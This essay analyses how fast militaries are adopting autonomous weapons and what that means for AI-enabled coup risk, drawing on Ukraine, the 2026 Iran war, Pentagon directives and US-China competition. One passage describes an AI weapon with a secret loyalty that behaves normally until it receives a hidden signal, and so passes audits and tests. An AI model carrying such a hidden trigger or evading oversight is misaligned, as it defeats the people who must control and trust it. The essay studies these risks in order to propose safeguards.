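When the Pentagon released the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, Horowitz told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense. If senior officials approve every autonomous weapon they review, the directive will delay each one only for as long as the review takes.

The directive sets no deadline for a decision, so how long approval takes depends largely on the people involved. Reluctant officials could hold a weapon up for a long time, but a president who wanted it quickly could replace them, seek a waiver or order a new directive. On a related matter, the Pentagon has shown some willingness to act without Congress. It wants Congress to pass a law establishing an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the services' drone efforts under one headquarters. If Congress does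 not, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to an internal memo of 30 November 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

Skeptics can reasonably reply that the reviews involve many people. Besides the four senior officials, the working group includes representatives of ten offices, among them the Pentagon's general counsel, its testing office and the Joint Chiefs' own legal counsel. All of them must be government employees or serving members of the armed forces, so a company could not put its own staff in the group. Their work creates documents about what a weapon is for and how it chooses targets. Anyone who wanted to turn such a weapon against the government would have to deceive, recruit or remove these people, and each option risks exposure. Legal reviewers must also consider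 domestic law, which gives them grounds to object to a weapon meant for use against Americans.

This protection is strongest against officers below the top. A general who wanted his own autonomous force could not get one through normal channels without people who don't answer to him noticing. The protection is weaker against a president, who chooses all four senior officials with the Senate's consent and can dismiss them. Even then, if a president suddenly demanded that the reviews be waived or the reviewers replaced, Congress and the public would have a warning, provided they heard about it in time.

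The directive's technical requirements also help guard against some of the routes to a coup that Forethought's "AI-Enabled Coups" describes. Reviewers must consider whether unauthorized people could interfere with a weapon, which should make hacking harder. The directive also calls for technology that relevant staff can audit and understand, and for tests that look for unexpected behaviour. These might expose an AI with a crude secret loyalty, but one that behaved normally until it received a hidden signal could still pass.

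The directive's reviews do almost nothing about a flawed command structure. Officials look for unauthorized interference, but a president who gives orders through the chain of command is authorized. There may also be no plot yet for the reviewers to notice. They could examine a drone carefully, find that it obeyed its commander every time, and record this as evidence that it was safe.

Adding a question to the review would partly fix this. Officials could require each developer to show how a weapon responds to an order to attack its own country's legislature, and who can change that response. The right response would be difficult to design, since a weapon that refuses orders too readily might fail in a war. But reviewers would know what to look for, and they would have to approve the developer's answer before the weapon reached the troops. A president could easily add this requirement to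 the directive, but a later president could remove it just as easily, so it would be safer in a law.

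## How war shortens adoption: Ukraine and Iran

Before Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, Ukraine took one to two years on average to test and approve an uncrewed system. It now does so in as little as two weeks, Steckler reports. Most of the delays that skeptics cite come from armed forces that were at peace, or whose enemies could not threaten their country's survival, so a large war is the most obvious reason their timetable could be wrong. Ukraine's record shows that war can cut years from adoption, but most of the drones it has adopted quickly still need a pilot.

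### How war removes delay

An army at war learns from its losses which weapons work, instead of having to guess as it does in peacetime. Peacetime also encourages delay, because an official is more likely to damage his career by approving a bad drone than by holding up a good one. Once soldiers are dying for lack of equipment, delay can be as deadly as a mistake, so leaders accept more failures, especially when the weapon is cheap enough to abandon.

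Ruzic describes how Ukraine responds to this urgency. Fundraising initiatives such as United24 and Come Back Alive use civilian donations to meet a particular unit's needs within days. The Brave1 programme moves civilian technology, including drones and AI vision systems, into combat within weeks. Developers work close to the units and send software updates under fire, so a pilot who finds a fault can tell someone who can fix it without waiting for several offices to agree on a formal requirement.

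Russia has a similar arrangement for the Lancet, an attack drone that it used in roughly 2,800 strikes up to mid-2024. When operators report that the Lancet's range is too short or its explosive too weak, engineers at its manufacturer, ZALA, send upgrades straight to them within weeks, without formal certification.

Even a war for survival didn't immediately remove every delay. The defence analyst Olena Kryzhanivska told Steckler that Ukraine's most senior leaders at first resisted small first-person-view drones, which a pilot flies using video from the drone's camera, because the drones seemed too low-tech. For the same reason, they later resisted drones that trail a fibre-optic cable. Russia gained an early advantage before demand from the front overcame the leaders' doubts.

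Some of Ukraine's most important software is also older than the country's reputation for speed suggests. Delta, the system that coordinates its drones, had been in development for six years when the full-scale invasion began. According to CSIS, it started in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers drew up for soldiers in the Donbas. Its developers added video streaming, secure messaging and drone coordination as the war required them.

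### What drones in Ukraine can do by themselves

By late 2026, target recognition and terminal guidance were in regular use in Ukraine. By early 2025, Ukrainian forces had begun flying Bumblebee drones, which can complete an attack by themselves and were funded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Ruzic reports that the drones had made more than 1,000 combat flights by that spring and have made thousands since. But Steckler says that drones a pilot flies all the way to the target still vastly outnumber semi-autonomous ones.

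Swarming is less advanced. Groups of drones that coordinate with one another still need at least one pilot, and jamming can disrupt the links between them. In January 2026 the head of the drone-guidance company The Fourth Law called the state of swarming "overstated". By August, one operator in the Ukrainian unit Lasar's Group was running five bombers (Mukhina, 2026, *One pilot, five bombers*), which means a raid needs fewer pilots but still needs some.

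Jamming is the main military reason to want autonomy, but armies have also found a way around it that keeps the pilot. A drone on a fibre-optic cable doesn't need a radio link, so jammers can't cut the pilot off. Russia and Ukraine both now use many of these drones. An army in a hurry will take whichever solution works first, which may not be the most autonomous one.

Russia seems to have gone further towards weapons that need no operator. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that Russia struck Kyiv on 2 December with autonomously guided drones, and that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets by themselves. Those designs would meet the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon.

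Kryzhanivska also cites Ivan Luzghin, a Ukrainian analyst who believes that Russia is using Ukrainian cities to test AI guidance. Russia sent roughly 60 to 65 jet-powered drones at Kyiv in daylight over 48 hours, although such drones work better at night. Luzghin infers from the pattern of attacks that Russia wanted to calibrate the drones' optical guidance and learn what they had hit from videos that civilians posted online. If he is right, the war is giving Russian engineers realistic data that no peacetime test could provide, including data from a capital city, where coup plotters would be likely to fight.

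Ground robots matter more than flying drones to the argument about coups, because plotters have to hold buildings as well as attack them. Livingstone's *‘We don’t have infantry’* (2026) reports that machines increasingly hold Ukraine's front line. Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman* says that in November 2026 Russian sources described an assault near the town of Lyman by 28 armed Ukrainian ground robots, some carrying grenade launchers or anti-tank weapons.

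Few of these robots can do much without an operator. In late August, Ukraine's Achilles brigade and the manufacturer Tencore tested AI navigation on ground robots during a combat mission, on a route that took 17 hours. The software looks for a path or for tracks left by other vehicles, checks whether an obstacle blocks the way, and follows preset rules if the robot gets stuck. Tencore calls this the first military operation with AI-controlled ground robots. But in December the company was still working on robots that could keep moving without an operator, a radio link or GPS, according to Militarnyi's *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* (2026). Tencore said most of the missions its customers had asked for needed this ability. To guard a building or control a crowd without an operator, robots would need to do much more than navigate.

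### Ukraine still recruits pilots

Ukraine has kept training large numbers of people to operate its drones. Steckler puts the number trained in 2025 at more than 50,000, but this is probably ten times too high. He cites a broadcaster's report of what appears to be a defence ministry statement. The ministry's own text, *Scaling up the aviation personnel training system in 2025*, gives the number as more than 5,000. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine trained about 100 future pilots in 2025, defence ministry says* (2026) repeats the lower number.

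But the ministry's figure may not cover all training. Skyfall, a drone manufacturer, says its own schools have trained more than 20,000 operators since 2023 (Kyiv Post, *So Where Does Ukraine Get So Many ‘Ace’ Drone Pilots From?*). Some were experienced pilots learning to fly a new model.

Recruitment continued through 2026. By September, Ukraine was forming its second new drone brigade of the year, according to unofficial sources cited in *Second drone brigade in two months* (Stanovych, 2026). *Foreign volunteers retrain as drone operators as Ukraine’s battlefield changes* (Katola, 2026) reports that some Western volunteers who had come to fight on the ground were retraining as drone pilots. Drone brigades also need people in other roles. CSIS estimates that a typical strike with one small drone takes three to six people, including an engineer who prepares the explosive and a commander who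 decides whether to attack.

Drones accounted for four out of five Russian targets Ukraine destroyed or damaged in 2025, according to Ukrainian military statistics in Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Drone Troops Claim Big Russian Kill Scores* (2026). This is good evidence for the skeptics because it shows that an army can do most of its killing with uncrewed weapons and still depend on people who could refuse to take part in a coup.

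Those people may be a small part of the army, though. Ukraine's drone branch, the Unmanned Systems Forces, has 2.5% of its military personnel and accounts for 35% of hits on enemy targets, according to Radio Svoboda's *Сили безпілотних систем*. Plotters who won over a branch like this would control far more firepower than its size suggests, even without autonomous weapons.

Ukraine is still recruiting pilots, but it wants to rely on them less. According to Mukhina, it is building autonomy into drones and ground robots because it is short of soldiers. The defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, has described a future in which robots do all the fighting. War gives Ukraine a strong reason to replace its operators, but it has replaced few of them after almost five years of full-scale fighting.

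### Faster targeting in the war with Iran

The United States began its war with Iran on 28 February 2026 and fought for 38 days before a ceasefire. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said President Trump had ordered the armed forces to destroy Iran's missiles and drones, its navy and its defence industry (White House, *Peace Through Strength*, 2026). American forces struck more than 13,000 targets.

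AI helped them find and process these targets quickly. The Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, grew out of Project Maven, the Pentagon's drone-video programme. In the first 24 hours of the war it helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets, ten times as many as were possible before Maven, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*.

An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images, said that staff could once process fewer than 100 targets a day, that computer vision raised this to 1,000, and that adding Anthropic's Claude to help operators raised it to 5,000. Steckler takes these figures from an excerpt of Katrina Manson's book about Project Maven. They probably describe how many targets the system could handle, because the armed forces struck far fewer.

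American forces struck an average of about 340 targets a day over the whole campaign, roughly a fifteenth of the 5,000 the official said they could process. Even on the first day they struck only a little over 1,000. Something other than target processing must have limited the pace. The most likely limits are aircraft, crews, munitions, commanders' approval and the number of targets worth hitting.

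The number of flights shows how much of this work remained. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) lists more than 11,000 targets and more than 11,000 combat flights in the first 29 days, or about one flight per target. Chomsky's *Operation Epic Fury* reports that the White House later counted only 10,200 air sorties over all 38 days, so the two counts must use different definitions. On either count, people had to plan thousands of missions, load the weapons, and fly or remotely pilot the aircraft. CSIS reports that when an American F-15E went down over Iran on 2 April, the rescue of its two crew members involved 155 aircraft and hundreds of personnel.

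Coup plotters with faster decision support would therefore still need soldiers, because people have to act on a list of targets. But the software reduces the work of making the list. Locating loyal commanders and opposition politicians might once have required many analysts, any of whom could have warned someone. Software like Maven could let a few people do this, which would make the preparations easier to hide.

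Speed may also make human approval less meaningful. Someone who has to check fifty times as many targets has less time to notice that one is wrong or illegal. The United States is formally investigating an airstrike on a school in the Iranian town of Minab that killed more than 175 children and teachers. Steckler does not claim that AI chose the target, but the case shows how much depends on the checks an army makes before it fires.

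### Which barriers would fall in a total war

Steckler judges that a total war against an equal adversary would reduce most of his eight barriers to adoption, but not all of them. His forecasts fit Ukraine's experience fairly well:

| Barrier | Steckler's forecast for a total war | Ukraine's experience |
|---|---|---|
| Political obstacles | Among the first to fall; budgets pass quickly | Civilians raise money for drones |
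| Bureaucratic processes | Speed up as political resistance fades | Approval times fell from one or two years to as little as two weeks |
| Cultural inertia | Causes problems early, then gives way | Senior leaders resisted small drones, then accepted them |
| Testing and evaluation | Speeds up, but commanders still reject weapons that put their own troops at too much risk | Units test cheap, piloted drones in combat |
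| Technical problems | More money and talent help, but the hardest problems may remain | Terminal guidance is in regular use; most drones still need pilots throughout |
| Industrial challenges | Output rises, but some components remain unavailable | Production has grown enormously but still relies on Chinese parts |
| Integration complexities | Remain serious, however urgent the war | Friendly fire and radio interference are common |
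| Oversight constraints | Some approvals speed up, but leaders keep their authority over force | A commander still approves a typical drone strike |

The match with Ukraine is weaker evidence for Steckler's forecasts than it looks, because he based them partly on Ukraine. The United States would also start from a different position, since Ukraine could build a new system around drones while the Pentagon has to connect new weapons to decades of older equipment. Ukraine also buys Chinese components, which China would presumably stop selling to the United States if the two countries were at war.

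American industry in the Second World War offers some separate support for Steckler's view that political and bureaucratic barriers fall quickly. The government set up the War Production Board within weeks of the attack on Pearl Harbor and gave it sweeping power over factories. But the country had already spent two years supporting its allies, so it did not start from nothing.

During the Second World War, manufacturers rushed the B-29 bomber into production before testing was complete, and the Army lost more B-29s to engine trouble than to enemy fire. The war removed the delay, but the engineering problem remained. A bomber force needed more people as it grew, and the Army could use the unreliable plane because its crews could cope with faults and leaders accepted the losses. An autonomous weapon has no crew to deal with a fault, so commanders might be slower to accept one that was equally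 unreliable.

Steckler expects this caution to lead a country at war to use large numbers of cheap, less capable drones instead of advanced autonomous ones. Ukraine has mostly done this. The skeptics' timeline of "decades" therefore looks wrong for piloted drones in a total war, but less clearly wrong for autonomous weapons. However, Ukraine did most of its fighting with much weaker AI than the best available in late 2026, so a country that went to war now might adopt autonomous weapons faster.

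The barriers to adoption that help most against a coup weaken early in a total war. These are political debate, bureaucratic review and careful testing, which give people outside the chain of command a chance to ask whom a weapon obeys. Shortages of batteries and chips last longer, but they provide no such scrutiny. The main protection left would be the soldiers who still operate the weapons.

### Wars fought far from home

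The United States usually fights abroad, and its survival is rarely at stake. Its wars in Iraq and Afghanistan drew much public and political attention early on, yet the Army and Marine Corps took several years to begin serious work on new counterinsurgency doctrine. Troops urgently requested vehicles that could survive roadside bombs. According to Steckler, the vehicles arrived years late, and hundreds of soldiers and marines died because of the delay. Losses showed what the troops needed, but the pressure on Washington was evidently too weak to force quick action.

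War did not reliably speed up battlefield decisions either. American pilots in Iraq in the early 2000s reported waiting about five minutes for permission to fire, while some later waited an hour in Afghanistan. The United States was at war in both periods, so the difference presumably reflects its rules and commanders' choices.

The Iran war was too short to show much about how quickly the Pentagon can adopt a weapon from scratch. The Pentagon mostly relied on earlier work. Maven had been in development for years, and the contract for the LUCAS attack drone was signed in the summer of 2025, months before the first strikes. The war also did not end political opposition. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both faced criticism and resignations in 2026 over their Pentagon contracts.

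A country can still benefit from another country's war. In July 2025 Ukraine formally invited Western manufacturers to test their weapons there in combat, and German contractors now send software updates directly to the front, Ruzic reports. A Ukrainian drone maker working with a British partner won the first phase of the Pentagon's Drone Dominance competition. Buying designs already proven in combat could save the Pentagon years of engineering and testing, even if the United States stays at peace. It would save less time on training and doctrine, which every army must develop for itself.

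### Whether wartime exceptions last

Ruzic argues that Ukraine's methods depend on an existential threat, because people won't tolerate loose rules and personal danger for long without one. Other countries can copy particular methods, such as placing engineers with combat units, but can't reproduce the conditions without a comparable war. If he is right, much of the old caution would return in peacetime.

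American history offers some support for this. The Army did not continue Task Force ODIN's wartime experimentation in its later programme to pair helicopters with drones. Haste in war can also lead to stricter rules afterwards. Rifle failures in Vietnam, for example, helped persuade Congress to create the Pentagon's testing office.

Other wartime changes become permanent. In March 2026, during the Iran war, the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, made Maven a programme of record, which gives it an established place in the Pentagon's plans and budgets. Maven had been moving toward that status for years, so the war was probably not the only cause. Ukraine has also built institutions that could survive a ceasefire, including a separate drone branch and 34 authorized training organizations, 19 of them for aerial drones. The soldiers, officials and companies who depend on such institutions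 will have reasons to defend them.

An army can also keep weapons after the exception that let it buy them has ended. If a government restored its two-year approval process when a war ended, it would still own the drones it had approved in two weeks. Someone would have to decide to re-examine or destroy them, and an army that feared another attack would be reluctant to do either.

Legal exceptions can also outlast a war, since the directive sets no time limit on a waiver of its senior reviews. A president who wanted to keep a loyal automated force after the war could leave the waiver in place. Congress could prevent this by making every wartime approval expire unless officials repeated the full review within a fixed period. Such a rule would be easier to pass before a war, since few legislators would want to slow weapons purchases during one.

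## Military competition between the United States and China

Armed forces may also hurry in peacetime if they expect a rival to field autonomous weapons first. Forethought warns that "competitive pressures could easily lead to rushed adoption without adequate safeguards". If so, skeptics can't count on peace to keep adoption slow, because the United States and China are already rivals.

### How a race could lower standards

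Each government fears that the other's machines will act faster or cost less than its own forces. Neither may want to remove human control from its weapons or cut testing short, but each would rather do so than lose a war. Bob Work, a former deputy defence secretary who helped bring AI into the American armed forces, asked how the United States would respond if its competitors "go to Terminators" that made bad decisions but made them faster. Scharre quoted this remark to Rodriguez as an example of what he calls an arms race in speed.

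A small model shows how fear alone could start such a race. Suppose that fielding autonomous weapons before they are ready lowers a country's payoff by 2, through accidents and lost control. Being the only country to have them raises its payoff by 1, and being the only country without them lowers it by 4. Compared with waiting, rushing leaves a government 1 worse off if its rival waits and 2 better off if its rival rushes. If the government thinks its rival will rush with probability *q*, its expected gain from rushing is 3*q* − 1, so it rushes when *q* is above one third. Two governments will therefore both wait if they trust each other's restraint, but if neither does, both will rush and each will end up 2 worse off than if both had waited.

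The model's numbers are invented, but it illustrates three conditions that the racing argument depends on. First, autonomy must give a real military advantage, because if falling behind did less harm than rushing, no amount of suspicion would justify rushing. Second, the advantage must come from removing people, because a country that gains as much by giving its soldiers better software can keep the soldiers. Third, governments need some way to see what their rivals have, or they will have to guess how far ahead or behind they are.

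### When removing people gives an advantage

Removing people helps most where they are too slow to respond at all, as in missile defence. Scharre compares this with high-frequency trading, where algorithms react within milliseconds, too fast for human traders to intervene. Markets have had sudden "flash crashes" as a result, and they now use circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too violently. Scharre worries about a "flash war" that escalates in the same way, with nobody able to pause it. He expects the fastest adoption in cyberwarfare, which already moves at machine speed and doesn't have to wait for supplies. The comparison with trading is weaker for a ground battle, where units spend much of their time moving or waiting for ammunition.

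Recent wars give the racing argument only partial support. In the war with Iran, software helped American forces find targets faster, but Steckler points out that this neither brought strategic success nor changed how the United States fights. He says nobody has adopted fully autonomous systems at scale because people still outperform them. A Chinese general who studied the wars in Ukraine and Iran would have good reason to want more drones and better targeting software, but much less reason to remove the human operators.

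That could change as the machines improve. Rodriguez suggested to Scharre that AI would probably become so good that any country that refused to use it would be at a serious disadvantage. Scharre agreed that war is becoming faster and more automated, but thought keeping people in control would probably be valuable even if AI became better at thinking.

Rivals will also struggle to tell who is ahead. Scharre told Rodriguez that governments can count ships and tanks but have no good way to compare two swarming algorithms without fighting. A government could therefore overestimate its rival's progress and rush to keep up, or overestimate its own and start a war. I expect the first mistake to be common in peacetime, since officials usually get more blame for underestimating an enemy than for overestimating one.

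Competition also gives armies a reason to test more carefully. Steckler cites reports that China is training soldiers in "counter-AI warfare", which includes corrupting an enemy's data and exploiting weaknesses in its algorithms. A hastily tested weapon would be an easy target for these methods, so American commanders expecting to fight China would need more evidence that a weapon worked than commanders facing a weaker enemy would.

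### The "AI-first" strategy

American leaders already describe military AI as a race. On 9 January 2026 the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, issued a strategy in which Hegseth ordered the armed forces to become "AI-first". He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment usually means how well an AI system's behaviour matches what people intend, so Hegseth was openly accepting some risk of unintended behaviour in order to move faster, as we would expect if the racing argument is right.

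He listed testing and certification among the "blockers" that officials must eliminate, and told them to weigh risks as if the country were at war. He also created a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. The board can't waive the laws on operational testing. It might be able to waive Directive 3000.09, which is departmental policy, although the directive has its own waiver procedure.

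The strategy set up seven projects and required each to give its first demonstration within six months. Swarm Forge pairs elite units with technology companies to find new ways of fighting with AI. Agent Network develops AI agents for managing battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes. Open Arsenal is supposed to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". GenAI.mil gives the department's three million civilian and military personnel access to commercial AI models.

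Much of this is software to help people, so the strategy is weak evidence that the United States will soon have weapons without operators. It is better evidence that competition weakens scrutiny. Officials can waive a rule much faster than factories can deliver a new weapon, so safeguards could disappear years before an automated force exists.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

The Pentagon also wants a single headquarters for autonomous warfare, and its plans grew quickly during 2026. In April, the general in charge of American forces in Latin America set up a small version, according to U.S. Southern Command's *Southcom establishes Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). The same month, Hegseth told a House committee that he would soon announce a "sub-unified" command. A senior commander can create this kind of headquarters inside an existing command with the defence secretary's approval,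 according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth signals new autonomous warfare sub-unified command*.

By June the Senate Armed Services Committee had proposed a full combatant command for robot warfare under a four-star general (Novelly, 2026, *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*). DefenseScoop reported that the command would have special powers over testing and limited powers to buy equipment. A command that tested the weapons it wanted to use would probably field them sooner, but outsiders would have less chance to examine them.

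On 30 September Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, with "service-like authorities", as described by Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*. He set up a team called Project Agincourt to prepare it, and ordered new career specialties in each service so that people could spend their careers working with autonomous systems. The team's leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, set these dates in their memo of 30 November, which Vincent obtained:

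| Step | Target date | Role of Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Send guidance to the armed forces and direct the services on robotics careers | 4 December 2026 | None needed |
| Discuss purchasing and service-like powers with Congress | 31 December 2026 | Would have to pass any new powers into law |
| Send the president a choice of first permanent commander | 7 January 2027 | The Senate confirms four-star appointments |
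| Begin initial operation | 1 October 2027 | Must authorize a new unified combatant command |

Congress also controls the command's funding. The Pentagon wants to start the command with money from a reconciliation bill, which the Senate can pass by simple majority, but Myers reported in October that the bill's passage was in doubt (*Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command*, 2026).

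If Congress passes no law, West and Strasiser expect the defence secretary to delegate powers he already has. He could presumably fall back on the sub-unified command he described in April. That would give the Pentagon a commander and a staff, though not the budget or independence of a separate service.

The Pentagon could meet its October 2027 date with few autonomous weapons, because a headquarters can begin work while its units still fly drones by remote control. The more immediate change would be in who gives the orders. Forethought recommends that no single person direct enough military AI to stage a coup, and a command that put the services' drones under one general would make that rule harder to follow. Congress might find one prominent general easier to watch than several obscure offices, but only if it kept asking about the general's weapons and whom they obey.

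The drive for common equipment has a similar drawback. According to Breaking Defense's *'Truly concerns me': DAWG director warns funding lapse could kill 'momentum'* (2026), Lieutenant General Steven Marks, who directs the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which took over the Replicator drone initiative, said that a special forces group in Alabama was using six to eight different systems in an exercise, each of which required different skills. He said the armed forces should choose one or two. Standardizing would shorten training and so speed up adoption, but an attacker who found a flaw in one drone could then exploit it in a large part of the force.

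### China's plans and the party's army

*Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey et al., 2025), a paper by a Harvard study group, reports that Chinese leaders affirmed "intelligentization" in 2020 as part of Xi Jinping's plan to modernize the People's Liberation Army by 2035. The term refers to the adoption of AI and other advanced technologies. A target set fifteen years ahead is compatible with slow adoption, and is closer to the skeptics' timetable than to Hegseth's.

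China has some advantages in adopting autonomous weapons. Its policy of "military-civil fusion" connects commercial AI developers with the armed forces, and its laws require companies to cooperate with state security bodies on request. A Chinese company would therefore find it much harder to insist on limits on military use, as Anthropic did in the United States. Chinese manufacturers also hold more than 80% of the world's commercial drone market, according to Steckler.

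Mishra and colleagues mostly describe uses in planning, training and officers' education. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University, for example, used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to generate military simulations. These uses suggest that China, like the United States, is adopting software first, but they are not good evidence that Chinese units have many autonomous weapons. China also hasn't fought a major war since 1979, so its officers have had little chance to learn what works in combat. In his strategy, Hegseth counts two decades of American combat data as an advantage that no other military can copy.

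Formal rules probably restrain China less than practical difficulties do. In a 2022 position paper at the United Nations, China endorsed safety and human control in general terms, but Mishra and colleagues found that the country had not adopted formal principles for military AI like those of the United States, Britain and India.

Politics may restrain China more. The People's Liberation Army belongs to the Communist Party, and political officers serve alongside its commanders to keep it loyal. Party leaders therefore have a strong reason to ask whom an autonomous weapon would obey. They might hesitate to field weapons that could keep fighting after losing contact with headquarters, or to let a few engineers control software that a large force depends on. Either worry would slow adoption or lead the party to favour weapons that need a constant link to headquarters.

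But the same concern could make autonomous weapons attractive to leaders who distrust their officers, because a machine has no political opinions and can't sympathize with protesters. These leaders would probably want the weapons to obey the party's leadership above everything else, which is close to what Forethought means by a flawed command structure. Political control might therefore delay automation in China but still produce a more dangerous automated force.

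### A spending race or a competition in adoption

Scharre rejects the phrase "arms race" for AI as a whole. Scholars use the phrase for unusually high defence spending caused by a rivalry between two countries, as with battleships in the early twentieth century. When Scharre spoke to Rodriguez in October 2025, he put AI's share of the American defence budget at 1%. That figure came from work Bloomberg had done a couple of years earlier, and he said the Pentagon had no good figure of its own.

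Estimates of military AI spending are unreliable. Mishra and colleagues cite one that puts AI spending by all the world's armed forces at $9.2 billion in 2023. One percent of the American military budget would have been more than $8 billion by itself, so the two estimates almost certainly count different things.

The administration's $1.5 trillion request for fiscal year 2027, about 50% larger than the 2026 budget, looks more like an arms race. Nearly $74 billion of it, or about 5%, would go to drones and counter-drone systems, according to the legal blog Inside Government Contracts. That figure isn't directly comparable with Bloomberg's, because it includes defences against drones and presumably many drones that people will fly. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group's share would rise from $226 million to $54.6 billion.

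Congress seems unlikely to provide all of the group's $54.6 billion. The administration requested $53.6 billion of it through reconciliation, and if that bill fails, the group could be left with $1 billion, or about 0.1% of the ordinary defence budget. Defense One (2026) listed the group's funding among the biggest potential drops if Congress resisted funding defence this way. Even if the bill passes, it might not speed things up much. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* criticises the Pentagon for having committed only half of the previous reconciliation money almost a year after Congress approved it.

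The committee recommended an extra $92 billion for priorities that include drones, so some money may come through the regular budget process. It also noted that its record budget would be 3.22% of the economy, well below the Cold War average. Scharre's objection therefore still holds for what Congress has funded, though it applies less well to the administration's ambitions than it did in 2025.

Scharre calls the contest a competition in adoption, and doesn't think money will decide it. He puts the gap between the leading American and Chinese AI companies at six to twelve months, but thinks the American armed forces are at least five years behind the frontier in using AI, perhaps ten. A lead of a few months between companies matters little if the military takes years to use their technology. Scharre says it isn't clear which country has the advantage in adoption.

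Skeptics should be careful with this view, because competition over adoption still creates pressure to hurry. Steckler argues that what the United States builds, tests and trains with before a war will matter far more than what it can improvise once one begins. But if the view is right, some ways of hurrying, such as cutting the tests that make soldiers trust a weapon, could leave a country further behind. The Pentagon may not see it that way, since Hegseth has ordered officials to measure how quickly they deploy AI.

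### Could AI researchers break the pattern?

Forethought's researchers expect AI to do so much of the research that weapons development becomes far faster, which would undermine forecasts based on the past. They calculate that if AI systems come to use computing power as efficiently as the human brain, companies could afford to run one to ten billion copies by 2030. Each copy would work about five times as many hours as a person, so together they would do the work of five to fifty billion people. They would also think faster, perhaps doing a month's thinking or more in a day.

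That forecast dates from April 2025 and depends on large technical advances. But AI already does a growing share of the research at the leading AI companies, so we should take the claim about design seriously. Much of that work is on software, where researchers can often test an idea quickly on a computer. Weapons designers can also do some of their testing in simulation, which one of Hegseth's seven projects is meant to improve, but eventually someone has to build the weapon and fly it.

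Faster design can save at most the time that design now takes. According to GAO, major American weapons programmes that had reached initial operation took an average of eleven years to get there. Suppose that design takes four of those years, and that production, testing, training and waiting for funding take the other seven. If AI made design ten times faster, the programme would still take 7.4 years. The real division varies between weapons, and AI would probably shorten some of the other stages too, but it would have to shorten nearly all of them to cut the total from eleven years to one or two.

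Production may be the hardest stage for the United States to speed up. Steckler reports that one manufacturer said building drones there is "literally 100 times more expensive" because American weapons can't use Chinese components. Skilled manufacturing workers in Ukraine earn $600 to $700 a month, compared with more than $5,000 in the United States. AI development also competes with weapons for factory capacity. Blue Water Autonomy, which builds uncrewed ships, needs the same Caterpillar engines that data-centre companies buy for their generators.

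Robots could eventually reduce labour costs. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot cost $18 an hour to run in 2025, and that mass production could bring this below $1. However, building the robots would first require more motors and batteries. Until then, better designs would be worth most to China, which already has the factories. AI-driven research could therefore increase American fears of falling behind without speeding up American production much.

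Simple weapons are a partial exception. The LUCAS attack drone probably reached combat so quickly in part because its maker, SpektreWorks, copied an Iranian design. The company may have as few as fifteen employees, and its contract was worth only $30 million. If AI could make good designs as easy to obtain as copying Iran's drone did, many small companies might be able to work that quickly.

Steckler thinks the speed of human evaluators limits the approval of autonomous weapons as much as the technology does. Hegseth wants soldiers to have the newest AI models within 30 days of public release, which would cut years from the delay Scharre described, at least for access to software. But a unit that received a new model every month would have little time to learn each one's faults. If AI progress speeds up, the armed forces may have to choose between the latest system and one they understand.

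The claim is strongest for software that runs on weapons an army already owns. An AI research team that wrote much better targeting or navigation software could improve thousands of drones without a new factory, provided the drones' onboard computers could run it. Officials might still insist on new tests and a senior review, but a government that believed it was falling behind its rival would be tempted to skip them. Large stocks of remotely operated drones would then be weaker evidence that armies will keep needing human operators.

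Faster research might also help a company secretly building its own force more than it would help an army, because the company wouldn't have to rewrite military doctrine or persuade thousands of officers to trust its weapons.

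## Cheap drones and the number of people needed to operate them

Drones that cost a few thousand dollars or less avoid many of the delays that hold up expensive weapons, even without AI to speed up their design. Most small attack drones in Ukraine cost under $1,000, and a guidance module adds about $300. Steckler reports that Ukraine makes hundreds of thousands of drones a month and uses roughly 9,000 a day. At $1,000 each, 9,000 drones would cost as much as 90 Switchblades, the American drones that made up most of the Replicator deliveries.

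Large numbers of cheap drones don't necessarily make a coup easier, though, because plotters would still have to win over the pilots. The number of people needed to operate each drone therefore matters more than the number of drones.

### Why cheap drones face fewer delays

The Pentagon can buy cheap drones through contracts far too small to count as major programmes. The LUCAS attack drone came through a scheme set up in 2022 to get new technology to troops faster, and it reached combat less than a year after a $30 million contract in the summer of 2025. On 3 December 2025, Central Command announced that it had sent a squadron of these drones to the Middle East, according to Seapower Magazine's *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR* (2026).

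Some orders go through even faster. In March 2026 the Army ordered more than 2,500 reconnaissance drones from the American company Skydio for over $52 million, and went from bid to award in less than 72 hours, according to Al Defaiya's *Skydio Wins U.S. Army Contract for 2,500 Reconnaissance Drones* (2026). The Army can buy this quickly only when a company already has a finished drone to sell, as Skydio did.

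Short production runs also reduce the loss from choosing a bad design. The Pentagon's main programme for small attack drones, Drone Dominance, holds a new competition about every six months. First-round winners each received orders for 1,500 to 3,000 drones. If a design disappoints, the Pentagon can buy a different one in the next round, whereas cancelling a fighter jet would waste years of work.

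Soldiers can also tolerate more failures in a weapon they expect to lose. Dan Driscoll, the Army secretary, wants the Army to treat drones more like ammunition, according to DroneXL's *US Army plans 1 million drone purchase* (2025). A drone that flies once doesn't need twenty years of spare parts, and a unit can send a second if the first misses.

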